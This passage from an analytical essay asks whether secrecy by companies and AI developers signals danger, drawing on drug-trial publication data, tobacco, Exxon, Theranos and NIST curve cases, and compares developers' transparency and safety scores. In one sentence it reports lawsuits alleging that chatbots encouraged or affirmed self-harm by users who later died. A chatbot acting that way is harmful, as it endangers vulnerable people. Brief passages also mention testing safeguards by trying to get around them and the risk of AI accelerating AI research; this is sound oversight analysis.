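Redacted contracts lead to much the same conclusion. Tian and Yu found that companies were more likely to black out parts of their contracts when new rivals offered similar products or when rivals often entered and left the market. Rivals with more cash or less debt than the company had the greatest effect. When competition was threatening, companies that redacted also gained more market share and earned higher returns, mainly if they had redacted research or licensing contracts. Tian and Yu caution that this doesn't prove the redactions caused the success, but companies hiding failures would be unlikely to show this pattern.

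Investors can even treat secrecy as good news. In *The Paradox of Innovation Nondisclosure*, Kankanhalli, Kwan and Merkley (2024) studied redactions in American listed companies' licensing contracts and classified by hand what the companies had hidden. Companies with valuable intellectual property in competitive markets were more likely to hide its details, and their share prices tended to rise afterwards.

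Redaction is a credible sign of valuable technology only if companies with nothing worth hiding have a reason not to redact too. The study's online appendix suggests one. Kankanhalli and colleagues found that a company was less likely to redact details of its technology if it had often done so before. They think investors become sceptical of a company that keeps claiming to have something valuable to hide.

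Kankanhalli and colleagues also looked at who had been reading each company's filings in the weeks before it filed a contract. Companies redacted more technical information when competitors made up a larger share of the readers, but they did not redact more payment or product terms. This fits the explanation that companies were protecting their technology, since a company hiding bad news from investors would have less reason to respond to competitors.

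Share prices also responded more favourably when institutions that invest heavily in companies with patents held more of the shares, but the response turned negative when other institutions held more. People who understand a technology may be better at judging whether a company has a good reason for secrecy, or they may be more tolerant of it.

These findings concern commercial value. A technology can be both excellent and dangerous, and investors may approve of a company keeping both facts from its rivals.

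The word "proprietary" can cover both information that competitors could use and bad news. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure would reduce the present value of a company's future cash flows. A secret formula meets this definition, and so does a test result that would drive away customers or bring a lawsuit. An AI developer that calls information proprietary is telling outsiders that publishing it would hurt the company financially, but not whether that is because competitors could use the information or because it is bad news.

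### Can AI developers prove that their models are safe?

Unravelling requires evidence that outsiders can check. Grossman's doctor can prove where he studied but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Similarly, an AI developer can publish the results of a particular test but can't prove that its model is safe in every situation. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat the test.

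Developers also control much of the access outsiders need to run their own tests. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws in them. Some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings. When safety is hard to prove, a safe developer gains less by publishing, so its silence is weaker evidence of danger. But a developer that prevents outsiders from checking has less claim to this excuse.

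Grossman proposed warranties as another solution for qualities that are hard to verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so the seller can offer to cover breakdowns. If the seller offers only a partial warranty, buyers suspect the car is poorly built. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for specified failures. This wouldn't work for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

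Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing proof, depending on what they are allowed to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options, from silence about a review to detailed or continuing public reports. If a developer announces only that a review took place, outsiders know that evidence exists but not what it shows. The developer can no longer claim to have nothing to publish, so its silence about the findings is more suspicious than if it had never mentioned the review.

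The same paper suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare developers. It could also bring the industry closer to the conditions for unravelling, because a rating is easy to publish and readers would notice if one were missing. But developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if they know the findings will stay private, so a strict rule on publication could lead to fewer reviews, much as a duty to publish can discourage testing.

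### Do outsiders know which tests exist?

Outsiders can interpret a developer's silence better if they know which tests it has run, and the safety frameworks that large developers publish help with this. If a developer promises a particular test before release in its framework but doesn't mention it in the safety report, there is cause for concern, because the developer either didn't run the test or is withholding the result.

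This reasoning works only if the framework stays the same or the developer announces any changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure how often developers change their frameworks without saying so. Twelve developers published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A non-profit, The Midas Project, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies didn't announce. Without records like these, a developer could quietly delete a promised test from its framework, and later readers of its safety report wouldn't know the test was missing.

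Outsiders know much less about models that developers use only internally. They may not know that such a model exists, so they can't notice that there is no report on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers should disclose whether and how they have tested these models' safeguards, for example by trying to get around them. It also warns that developers may be reluctant to publish results that suggest the safeguards are inadequate. If a developer published its methods but not its results, outsiders would at least know that there were results to ask about.

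Even a long safety report may contain only part of the evidence. Milgrom's example of the selective seller suggests that if a developer has probably run other tests of the same kind, readers should assume the missing results are no better than the weakest one in the report. They should be more cautious about drawing conclusions about a different kind of danger, because a model's resistance to producing insults is weak evidence of whether it would help someone make a weapon.

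### What would disclosure cost a developer?

The risk of disclosure depends on how much detail the developer gives. A full description of a model's training data could help competitors copy it. The exact questions used in a test of biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon, which is an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. But a developer can often say whether a model passed a test without revealing the questions or the training data. These risks therefore make a refusal to give even a summary harder to explain than a refusal to publish the details.

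Some disclosures could make AI more dangerous without revealing anything about weapons. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that if developers report how much computing power they give their internal models, competitors may see an increase and speed up their own work. But outside experts who read about a developer's safeguards may find weaknesses and help fix them. Disclosure may therefore be less harmful overall than it seems to the developer.

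Costs and missing evidence can also occur together. In the numerical example, suppose that half the firms have no evidence and that publishing costs the other half 10 points. Firms with evidence would then stay silent if they scored below about 52, including some that are safer than average. Outsiders should rate a silent firm at about 42, close to the 41 they would give it without the cost. More than half of the firms with evidence would be hiding it, but any one firm's silence would still be only mildly bad news.

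### Who would punish a silent developer?

Firms in the basic model publish their safety levels because outsiders reward safe firms. AI customers reward safety for some risks. A bank may pay more for an AI model that is less likely to leak its data, and will wonder why a supplier says nothing about leaks. But if someone else used the same AI model to make a biological weapon, the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Most of that harm would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people other than the developer and its customers.

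If customers won't pay more for protection against a danger, a developer has little commercial reason to publish even excellent test results on it, so its silence may be almost no evidence about the model. Some of the dangers that matter most to the public are of this kind, and silence about them is least informative unless regulators, investors or employees reward openness instead.

Developers publish more about abilities than about risks, which fits this explanation. Customers pay for ability, so a developer that published no ability tests would look as if it had something to hide. Most developers in the 2025 transparency index were silent about risk results, but it would be rash to conclude that all of them had found something alarming.

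Silence is stronger evidence of bad news when a developer published a test result for its previous model but not for the next one, particularly if its competitors still publish theirs. Outsiders then know that the developer can run the test and was once willing to accept the drawbacks of publishing. It may have dropped the test because a better one replaced it, but it could easily say so.

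## What have secretive organisations turned out to be hiding?

Organisations have used secrecy to hide weapons research, harmful products and products that didn't work. In at least one famous case, outsiders spent years suspecting a plot that didn't exist. People who treat secrecy as a warning usually cite the cases that ended in scandal. To find out how reliable the warning is, researchers need a record of everything an organisation could have published, good news or bad, and drug trials come closest to providing one.

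### Antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to register the relevant trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand, say how it will analyse them, and report the results to the agency. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never appear in a medical journal.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used FDA reviews to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then looked for matching journal articles, and wrote to the manufacturers when they couldn't find one. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. The table groups the negative and questionable trials as unfavourable.

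| | Unfavourable result | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | 22 | 1 |
| Published | 14 | 37 |
| Total | 36 | 38 |

These figures give the likelihood ratio of silence:

(22 ÷ 36) ÷ (1 ÷ 38) ≈ 23

A ratio of 23 would raise a 10% suspicion to about 72%, compared with 14% for the ratio of 1.5 in the earlier invented example. Almost half of these trials were unfavourable, so the starting figure here was much higher than 10%. A doctor who knew only that a particular trial was unpublished could have been 96% sure that its result was unfavourable.

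Silence about drug trials was so informative because every company had a result and couldn't claim it had never looked. Companies also had few reasons to withhold a favourable result, since it would help to sell the drug.

The ratio of 23 is imprecise because only one favourable trial went unpublished. If there had been two, the ratio would have been about 12. Among the 105 trials in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, 27 of 52 unfavourable trials went unpublished, compared with 1 of 53 favourable ones, a ratio of about 28. Those 105 trials include the original 74, so this is not independent confirmation.

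Journals and Congress later required companies to register trials publicly. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier analysis for four newer drugs. Unpublished trials had become less common, but all six of them were unfavourable, and five tested the same drug, vilazodone. Companies had published all 15 favourable trials and the other nine unfavourable ones in journals.

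Publishing a trial did not always mean reporting its result openly. Journals published 14 of the unfavourable trials in the 2008 study, but the articles presented 11 of them as successes, usually by highlighting a result other than the one the company had told the FDA it would measure. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the published trials had succeeded, while the FDA counted 51% of all the trials as successes.

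These numbers have limits. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the trials back or journals had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article that combined several trials, and they studied the drugs' effectiveness, not their safety. All 12 drugs beat a placebo when the researchers pooled the trials, but the benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

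The ratio also applies to trials, not companies. Ten of the 12 drugs had at least one unpublished trial, and the other two each had at least one that a journal article had presented too favourably. A doctor who learned that a manufacturer had withheld a trial's results could have inferred a lot about that trial, but not much about whether the drug was worse than the others.

*Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples of similar problems from 40 medical conditions. Because it includes only known cases, it can't show how often organisations stay silent without having anything to hide.

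### Cigarettes

For about four decades, cigarette makers concealed what they knew about smoking. In the early 1950s, scientists published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954, most of the large American manufacturers responded with a newspaper advertisement that questioned the evidence and promised to help investigate it.

Their own employees were less doubtful. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ten years later the chief lawyer of another manufacturer, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

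In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month an anonymous sender posted about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's documents to Stanton Glantz, a medical professor in California. Lawsuits by American states forced the industry to release millions more pages. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

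The tobacco companies talked about cancer constantly and cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes it. The public did not need the leak to learn of the danger, because the US Surgeon General had announced in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The documents mainly revealed that the companies had privately accepted much of what they were disputing in public.

On some questions, though, the companies were ahead of independent scientists. In unpublished experiments in the 1980s, a laboratory in Cologne owned by Philip Morris found that the smoke drifting from the end of a cigarette was more toxic, gram for gram, than the smoke a smoker inhales. These results would have been useful to people then arguing about smoking in offices and restaurants.

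### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015 journalists discovered memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since at least 1977. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) went through 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. They found 16 of the scientists' temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared each one with the warming that followed.

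Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's warming projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. The company's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. One of the projections appeared in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers.

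Meanwhile, most of the company's public communications on the subject promoted doubt. It exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models, including the kind its own scientists were using. The company, which became ExxonMobil after a merger in 1999, denies that it hid what it knew. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice for lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

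Exxon published some of this science. Of the 12 documents containing projections, five were papers in scientific journals and seven were internal memos. The projections were about as accurate as those universities and governments were publishing at the time. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as independent scientists did, which also means it didn't know much more.

An outsider in 1985 who wanted to know whether burning oil was dangerous would have learned little from Exxon's behaviour but a great deal from scientific journals. The memos are more useful for judging the company's honesty, because it is hard to argue that Exxon's managers were merely unconvinced by the science when their own staff had produced some of it.

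### Meta's research on young users

A more recent case, parts of which are still disputed, involves Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. Company researchers wrote on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that, on the 11 other problems in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

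More came out through lawsuits. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, Meta ran a study in 2020 called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing alleges that Meta then cancelled the study instead of publishing it. Meta said it stopped because its method was flawed.

It is reasonable to worry about the study's method, because people who give up Facebook for a study may expect to feel better and report that they do. But Meta could have published the result with that warning. Independent economists led by Hunt Allcott published a similar experiment in the same year and found small improvements in well-being.

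Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes other court documents, in which Meta set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. The documents also indicate that Meta rebuffed employees who wanted to study its effects on teenagers. If so, Meta never gathered some of the evidence about those effects, and no leak could have revealed it. Companies have an incentive to avoid such research, since Meta's critics have relied heavily on studies that Meta paid for, and a rival that had never studied its young users would have had fewer embarrassing documents to leak.

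In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta to blame in a lawsuit over social media addiction, and the company appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

Concealment was also a central accusation against Meta in another trial that month in Oakland, California. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) mentions one document that called young users "the best ones" and another that described teenagers as "hooked". Eight days after that report, Meta settled with 47 states and promised stronger protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*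 (2026). The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) gives the amount as "up to" $17 billion.

The settlement ended the Oakland trial without resolving whether Meta had unlawfully hidden its research. The size of the payment suggests that Meta thought it might lose, though the states had made other claims too. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general. Meta's internal studies are useful evidence, but they don't settle that question the way the evidence on smoking and lung cancer did.

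### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It revealed almost nothing about how its machine worked, and said it had to protect trade secrets from larger rivals. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

Theranos's blood-testing machine couldn't do what its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, claimed. In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, relying partly on former employees, reported that the company was running most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. Federal inspectors then found serious problems in its laboratory, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own device. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

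Theranos was hiding a failure, so anyone who took its secrecy as evidence of a machine too powerful to discuss would have been wrong. The failure could still hurt people, because a patient who got a wrong blood test result might take the wrong medicine or miss a serious illness.

Many investors mistakenly took Theranos's secrecy as a sign that it had something worth stealing. The inference had some basis, since share prices tend to rise when listed companies redact details of their technology. But those companies generally have real products that customers and partners can examine. Theranos was private, and few people outside it had compared its machine with a standard one.

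In early 2015, months before Carreyrou's first article, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis pointed out that Theranos had published almost nothing in medical journals, so other scientists couldn't judge its claims. He could see this problem without knowing what the company was hiding. A company can show that its blood test is accurate by testing the same patients with its own machine and a standard one, and it can publish the comparison without revealing how its machine works.

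### The missing papers on nuclear fission

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Flyorov wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and no new American papers on nuclear fission. The leading researchers in the field seemed to have stopped publishing.

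Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made fission research secret because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right about the Americans. The physicist Leo Szilard had been urging his colleagues since 1939 to keep such research from Germany, and from 1940 American journals held back papers on it.

This silence was unusually strong evidence for several reasons. Fission had been one of the most popular topics in physics, with around 100 papers in the year after its discovery. Physicists build their careers on publication and don't normally keep good results to themselves, yet those working on fission had all stopped publishing at about the same time. Many American physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, but that would have reduced the number of papers in every branch of physics rather than eliminating those in one.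 Flyorov also knew enough about fission to see why a government might want to hide research on it.

The secrecy was a sign of danger in this case, but the danger was of a different kind from that of cigarettes. American physicists were hiding a weapon because they expected it to work, not because they wanted to cover up a defect.

Their silence also revealed part of the secret it was meant to protect. Flyorov might have noticed nothing if American journals had kept printing minor papers on fission. His discovery probably didn't change the course of the war, because Soviet spies in Britain had already sent Moscow much more detailed information about the bomb. Historians disagree about how much his letter influenced Stalin's decision to start a programme later that year.

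### The unexplained numbers in American cryptography

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign and encrypt messages. Software across the internet came to rely on them. The main ones have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod *p*" means that only remainders after division by *p* count. Almost any value of *b* should be secure, as far as anyone knows. But if somebody had secretly discovered that a few values were weak, they could have chosen one of those and read other people's messages.

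To guard against this, the designers calculated *b* by putting another number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles a number so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. This prevented a cheat from picking a weak *b* and then calculating its seed, but a cheat could still have tried one seed after another until a weak curve came up.

The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, which did not explain how it had chosen them. The designers could have avoided much of the suspicion by using something nobody controls, such as the digits of pi, as another group did for its own curves in 2005.

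People had good reason to distrust the NSA. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency did put a backdoor (a hidden way to defeat the security) into a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which also contained unexplained constants. Doubts about the NIST curves grew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

When a cryptographer asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds in 2014, Solinas said he had made them by hashing a joke sentence, but could no longer remember the sentence or the exact procedure. In 2019 NIST told the engineer Steve Weis that it had no documents relevant to his freedom of information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. To a suspicious outsider, these answers would have looked like a poor cover story.

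In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI had helped to find the source of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a prize for finding the source, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) reports that the seed of the widely used P-256 curve comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997.

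This makes a backdoor very unlikely, because a cheat would have had too few seeds to choose from. Two other cryptographers had described a way to rig the curves, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda generously assumed that the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable curves that followed from it. That gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰, which is a trillion times too few. About half of the usable curves that the procedure generates never appeared in the standards, which remains unexplained. Valsorda included the 16 options to allow for this.

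The NSA hadn't been hiding anything about how it made the seeds. Solinas had given an honest but wrong answer, and in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, Robinson (2026) says the suspicion arose because nobody could remember the right one. Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, reasoning that if the NSA had known of a weakness in 1997, independent researchers would probably have found it in the decades since.

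Both NSA standards contained unexplained numbers from the agency, but only one had a backdoor. The agency's silence wasn't enough to tell which one, and researchers found out by studying the mathematics. In 2007 two Microsoft employees showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could have given themselves a way to predict its output. Several years later, Snowden's documents made it look as if the NSA had done that.

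### Why a list of scandals can't settle the question

The cigarette, Exxon and Theranos cases are famous because the hidden facts were shocking, so they are not a fair sample of the secrets that organisations keep (a selection effect). Companies also keep millions of recipes, customer lists and production methods secret, and these get little public attention.

Scientists have a similar problem with their own results, because they publish positive findings and leave the rest in a drawer. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who later worked on the antidepressant study, named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In the worst case Rosenthal imagined, the journals would contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance.

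Dull corporate secrets tend to stay secret, because employees leak documents that trouble them and journalists print what will interest readers. Lawsuits have a similar bias, because they usually open the files of companies accused of causing harm. Even the harmless NSA seeds became well known only because people had long suspected something sinister.

The table describes two invented industries, A and B, each with 1,000 companies. In both, 100 companies have a dangerous product, and 90 of those keep quiet about it.

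| | A: dangerous | A: safe | B: dangerous | B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 90 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Open | 10 | 810 | 10 | 90 |

In a hypothetical industry A, 90% of dangerous companies and 10% of safe ones are silent, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If 10% of all companies in the industry are dangerous, half of the silent ones are dangerous. In industry B, 90% of both kinds are silent, so the ratio is 1 and silence is not evidence that a company is dangerous.

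Suppose journalists eventually expose one in nine of the companies hiding a danger. Each industry then produces a list of ten scandals, and the two lists could look alike. In industry B, 810 of the 900 silent companies are safe, but readers of its list might conclude that silent companies are usually dangerous. A longer list wouldn't help, because every scandal on it would still come from the same cell of the table, and calculating the ratio requires all four cells.

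The antidepressant study could count both successful and unsuccessful trials, published or not, because the FDA had listed them before anyone knew their results. It included the successful trials that companies published, which would never appear on a list of scandals, and the one successful trial that nobody published.

Lists of scandals can also understate the danger of secrecy, because they leave out harmful secrets that never came out. The cigarette makers kept theirs for decades, and might have kept them longer if they had written less down. The number of silent companies that are dangerous is probably higher than the scandals suggest, but so is the number that are safe, and we can't compare the two from a list of scandals.

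A list is still good evidence for more modest claims. The tobacco documents prove that a large industry with thousands of workers can mislead the public about a deadly product for decades, so it is wrong to argue that such a secret would be impossible to keep. But they don't show how likely any particular silent company is to be hiding one.

Researchers could get a better estimate by choosing secrets before they know what is in them. The redacted contracts of American listed companies are one possible source, because the approvals to redact that Tian and Yu studied lasted at most ten years. Researchers could take a random sample of old redactions, obtain the full texts, and count how many hid bad news and how many hid only a price or a formula. For comparison, they would also need to count the bad news in contracts that companies had published in full.

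## Are the more secretive AI developers the more dangerous ones?

Eight AI developers have scores on both a transparency index and a safety index, and the more secretive ones tend to score worse on safety. This is only weak evidence that secrecy is a sign of danger, because the sample is small and a developer can score badly on safety just by publishing little. Developers also have many reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with danger.

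### Why AI developers keep secrets

A motive for secrecy is a sign of danger only if developers of dangerous models have it more often than developers of safe ones. The table lists six common motives.

| Motive | What a developer may hide | The motive is more likely when the technology is |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Training methods, model size, computing power | Valuable |
| Theft of the model | Weights, details of security | Valuable or dangerous |
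| Information hazards | Answers about weapons, unfixed software flaws | Dangerous |
| Copyright lawsuits | Training data | Neither |
| Legal liability | Records of harm to users | Dangerous |
| Fear of regulation | Alarming abilities or incidents | Dangerous, or seems so |

Competition probably explains most of the secrecy about how developers build their models. Six of the 13 developers in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points in 2025 for disclosing information about their models, such as size and architecture. Rivals could use these facts to copy a good model, whether or not it was dangerous.

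Some abilities make a model both valuable and dangerous. The ability to find flaws in software, for example, is useful to both the software's makers and criminals. But outsiders can learn a lot about a released model's abilities by using it. Once they know how capable it is, they can infer little more about the danger from its developer's silence about its size.

A developer that sells access to a model has to keep the weights secret, or a thief could run the model without paying. If the model is dangerous, this secrecy also protects the public, because a thief could train away the model's safeguards.

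Of these motives, avoiding information hazards is the clearest sign of danger, since a developer whose model can't give useful help with weapons has no dangerous answers to hide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Publishing the details before anyone had fixed the flaws would have helped criminals, but Anthropic could safely tell the public that they existed.

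Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide what they trained on, such as pirated books, even if their models are harmless. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Some of the industry's low scores on training data may reflect this legal risk.

Secrecy to limit liability for harm to users is more closely connected with danger, because a company whose product hurts people has more records of harm to protect. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by relatives who later died by suicide. But lawyers also tell companies with a good defence to say little, and a chatbot that harms vulnerable users may not help someone make a weapon.

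Developers may also worry about how governments will react. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. A later version is now on the market, but other developers could reasonably have concluded that publicising what a model can do is risky. Developers of the most capable models have the most reason to worry, although officials can also be alarmed by a harmless model.

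Outsiders usually can't observe a company's motive for secrecy, but they can narrow the possibilities by looking at what it withholds. A company that doesn't disclose its training data is probably concerned about competition or copyright. Those concerns make it harder to explain why a company would withhold the results of a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

### Comparing transparency and safety scores

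The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the latest edition of its safety index, it collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the developers in six areas, such as how they test for risks and how they plan to control future AI. Eight of the nine also appear in the 2025 transparency index. The last column of the table shows how far apart each developer's ranks in the two indexes are.

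| Developer | Transparency (out of 100) | Rank | Safety (out of 4.3) | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 |

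Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squares of the differences add up to 18, so for eight companies the correlation is

1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × (8² − 1)) ≈ 0.79

Fewer than one in 40 random orderings would match this closely. But the result depends heavily on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which take the top three places on both lists. Among the other five developers, the correlation is only 0.2.

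The safety index also rewards disclosure directly. One of its six areas is information sharing, where a developer gets credit for answering the institute's survey. Averaging the letter grades for only the other five areas leaves the eight companies in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.79.

The other areas depend on disclosure too. The experts gave every developer that had not published a safety framework a D− or an F in that area. Four of the eight developers answered the survey, and those four have the highest safety scores. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practices.

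The link between transparency and safety probably isn't just a result of experts marking companies down for silence. The institute's grades for current harms draw on outsiders' tests of the models and on reports of serious incidents, and their rank correlation with transparency is about 0.91, with tied companies sharing a rank. However, the experts knew which company they were grading, and a good reputation may have raised some companies' grades in every area.

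The two indices also cover different periods. Wan and colleagues gathered their evidence between May and September 2025, months before the safety index's cut-off. Companies can change a lot in that time. Between the last two editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The link disappears for some kinds of secrecy. Developers that hide how they build their models don't seem to have worse safety practices. Of the 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build a model, Mistral earned none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each, the lowest scores among the eight developers. On safety, Mistral ranks eighth, Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI sixth. Their average rank is 4.25, compared with 4.75 for the other four.

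### What the comparison leaves out

The safety index doesn't cover IBM, the leader on transparency. The Future of Life Institute chooses mainly companies with the most capable models, and IBM doesn't build frontier models. IBM's models are probably less dangerous than leading developers' models because they can do less, and the company also has fewer valuable secrets to protect. Adding IBM to the comparison would make openness and safety look more closely linked, even though its models' limited capabilities could explain both.

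Good safety practices also don't guarantee that a company's models are safe. Anthropic ranks first on both lists, but it built Mythos, a very powerful model. A careful developer of such a model may put more people at risk than a careless developer of a weak one. The best overall safety grade was only a C+.

A third factor, such as company size, might account for both scores, since large developers have the staff to run safety tests and answer questionnaires. Chinese law requires developers to file information about their algorithms with the government and carry out security assessments, so DeepSeek and Alibaba may tell officials things that neither index counts.

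Openness can also make a company look worse. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Critics could spot the change because the companies had published their safety frameworks. Mistral hasn't published one, so critics had less to compare.

### The evidence METR could not publish

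Anthropic is the most transparent of the eight, but it has withheld evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research, one of the most important questions about AI risk. If AI models help build better models, which then do even more of the research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them. In METR's assessment of this speed-up at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

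Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, a combined score across many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

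So the main conclusion was still visible, and the main effect of the redactions was to keep readers from checking it and from judging whether the speed-up will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon slow progress can't tell how carefully METR considered that possibility.

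Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that the company has methods worth copying, which is mild evidence that the speed-up is real. But the explanation doesn't show whether Anthropic cared more about protecting its lead or about the risk that faster progress at several companies would make AI more dangerous for everyone.

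METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The redacted evidence may therefore be no more alarming than what METR published, although Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could make in public.

In an earlier case, outsiders learned how the public version of Anthropic's August risk report differed from the private one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also said an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a figure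 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

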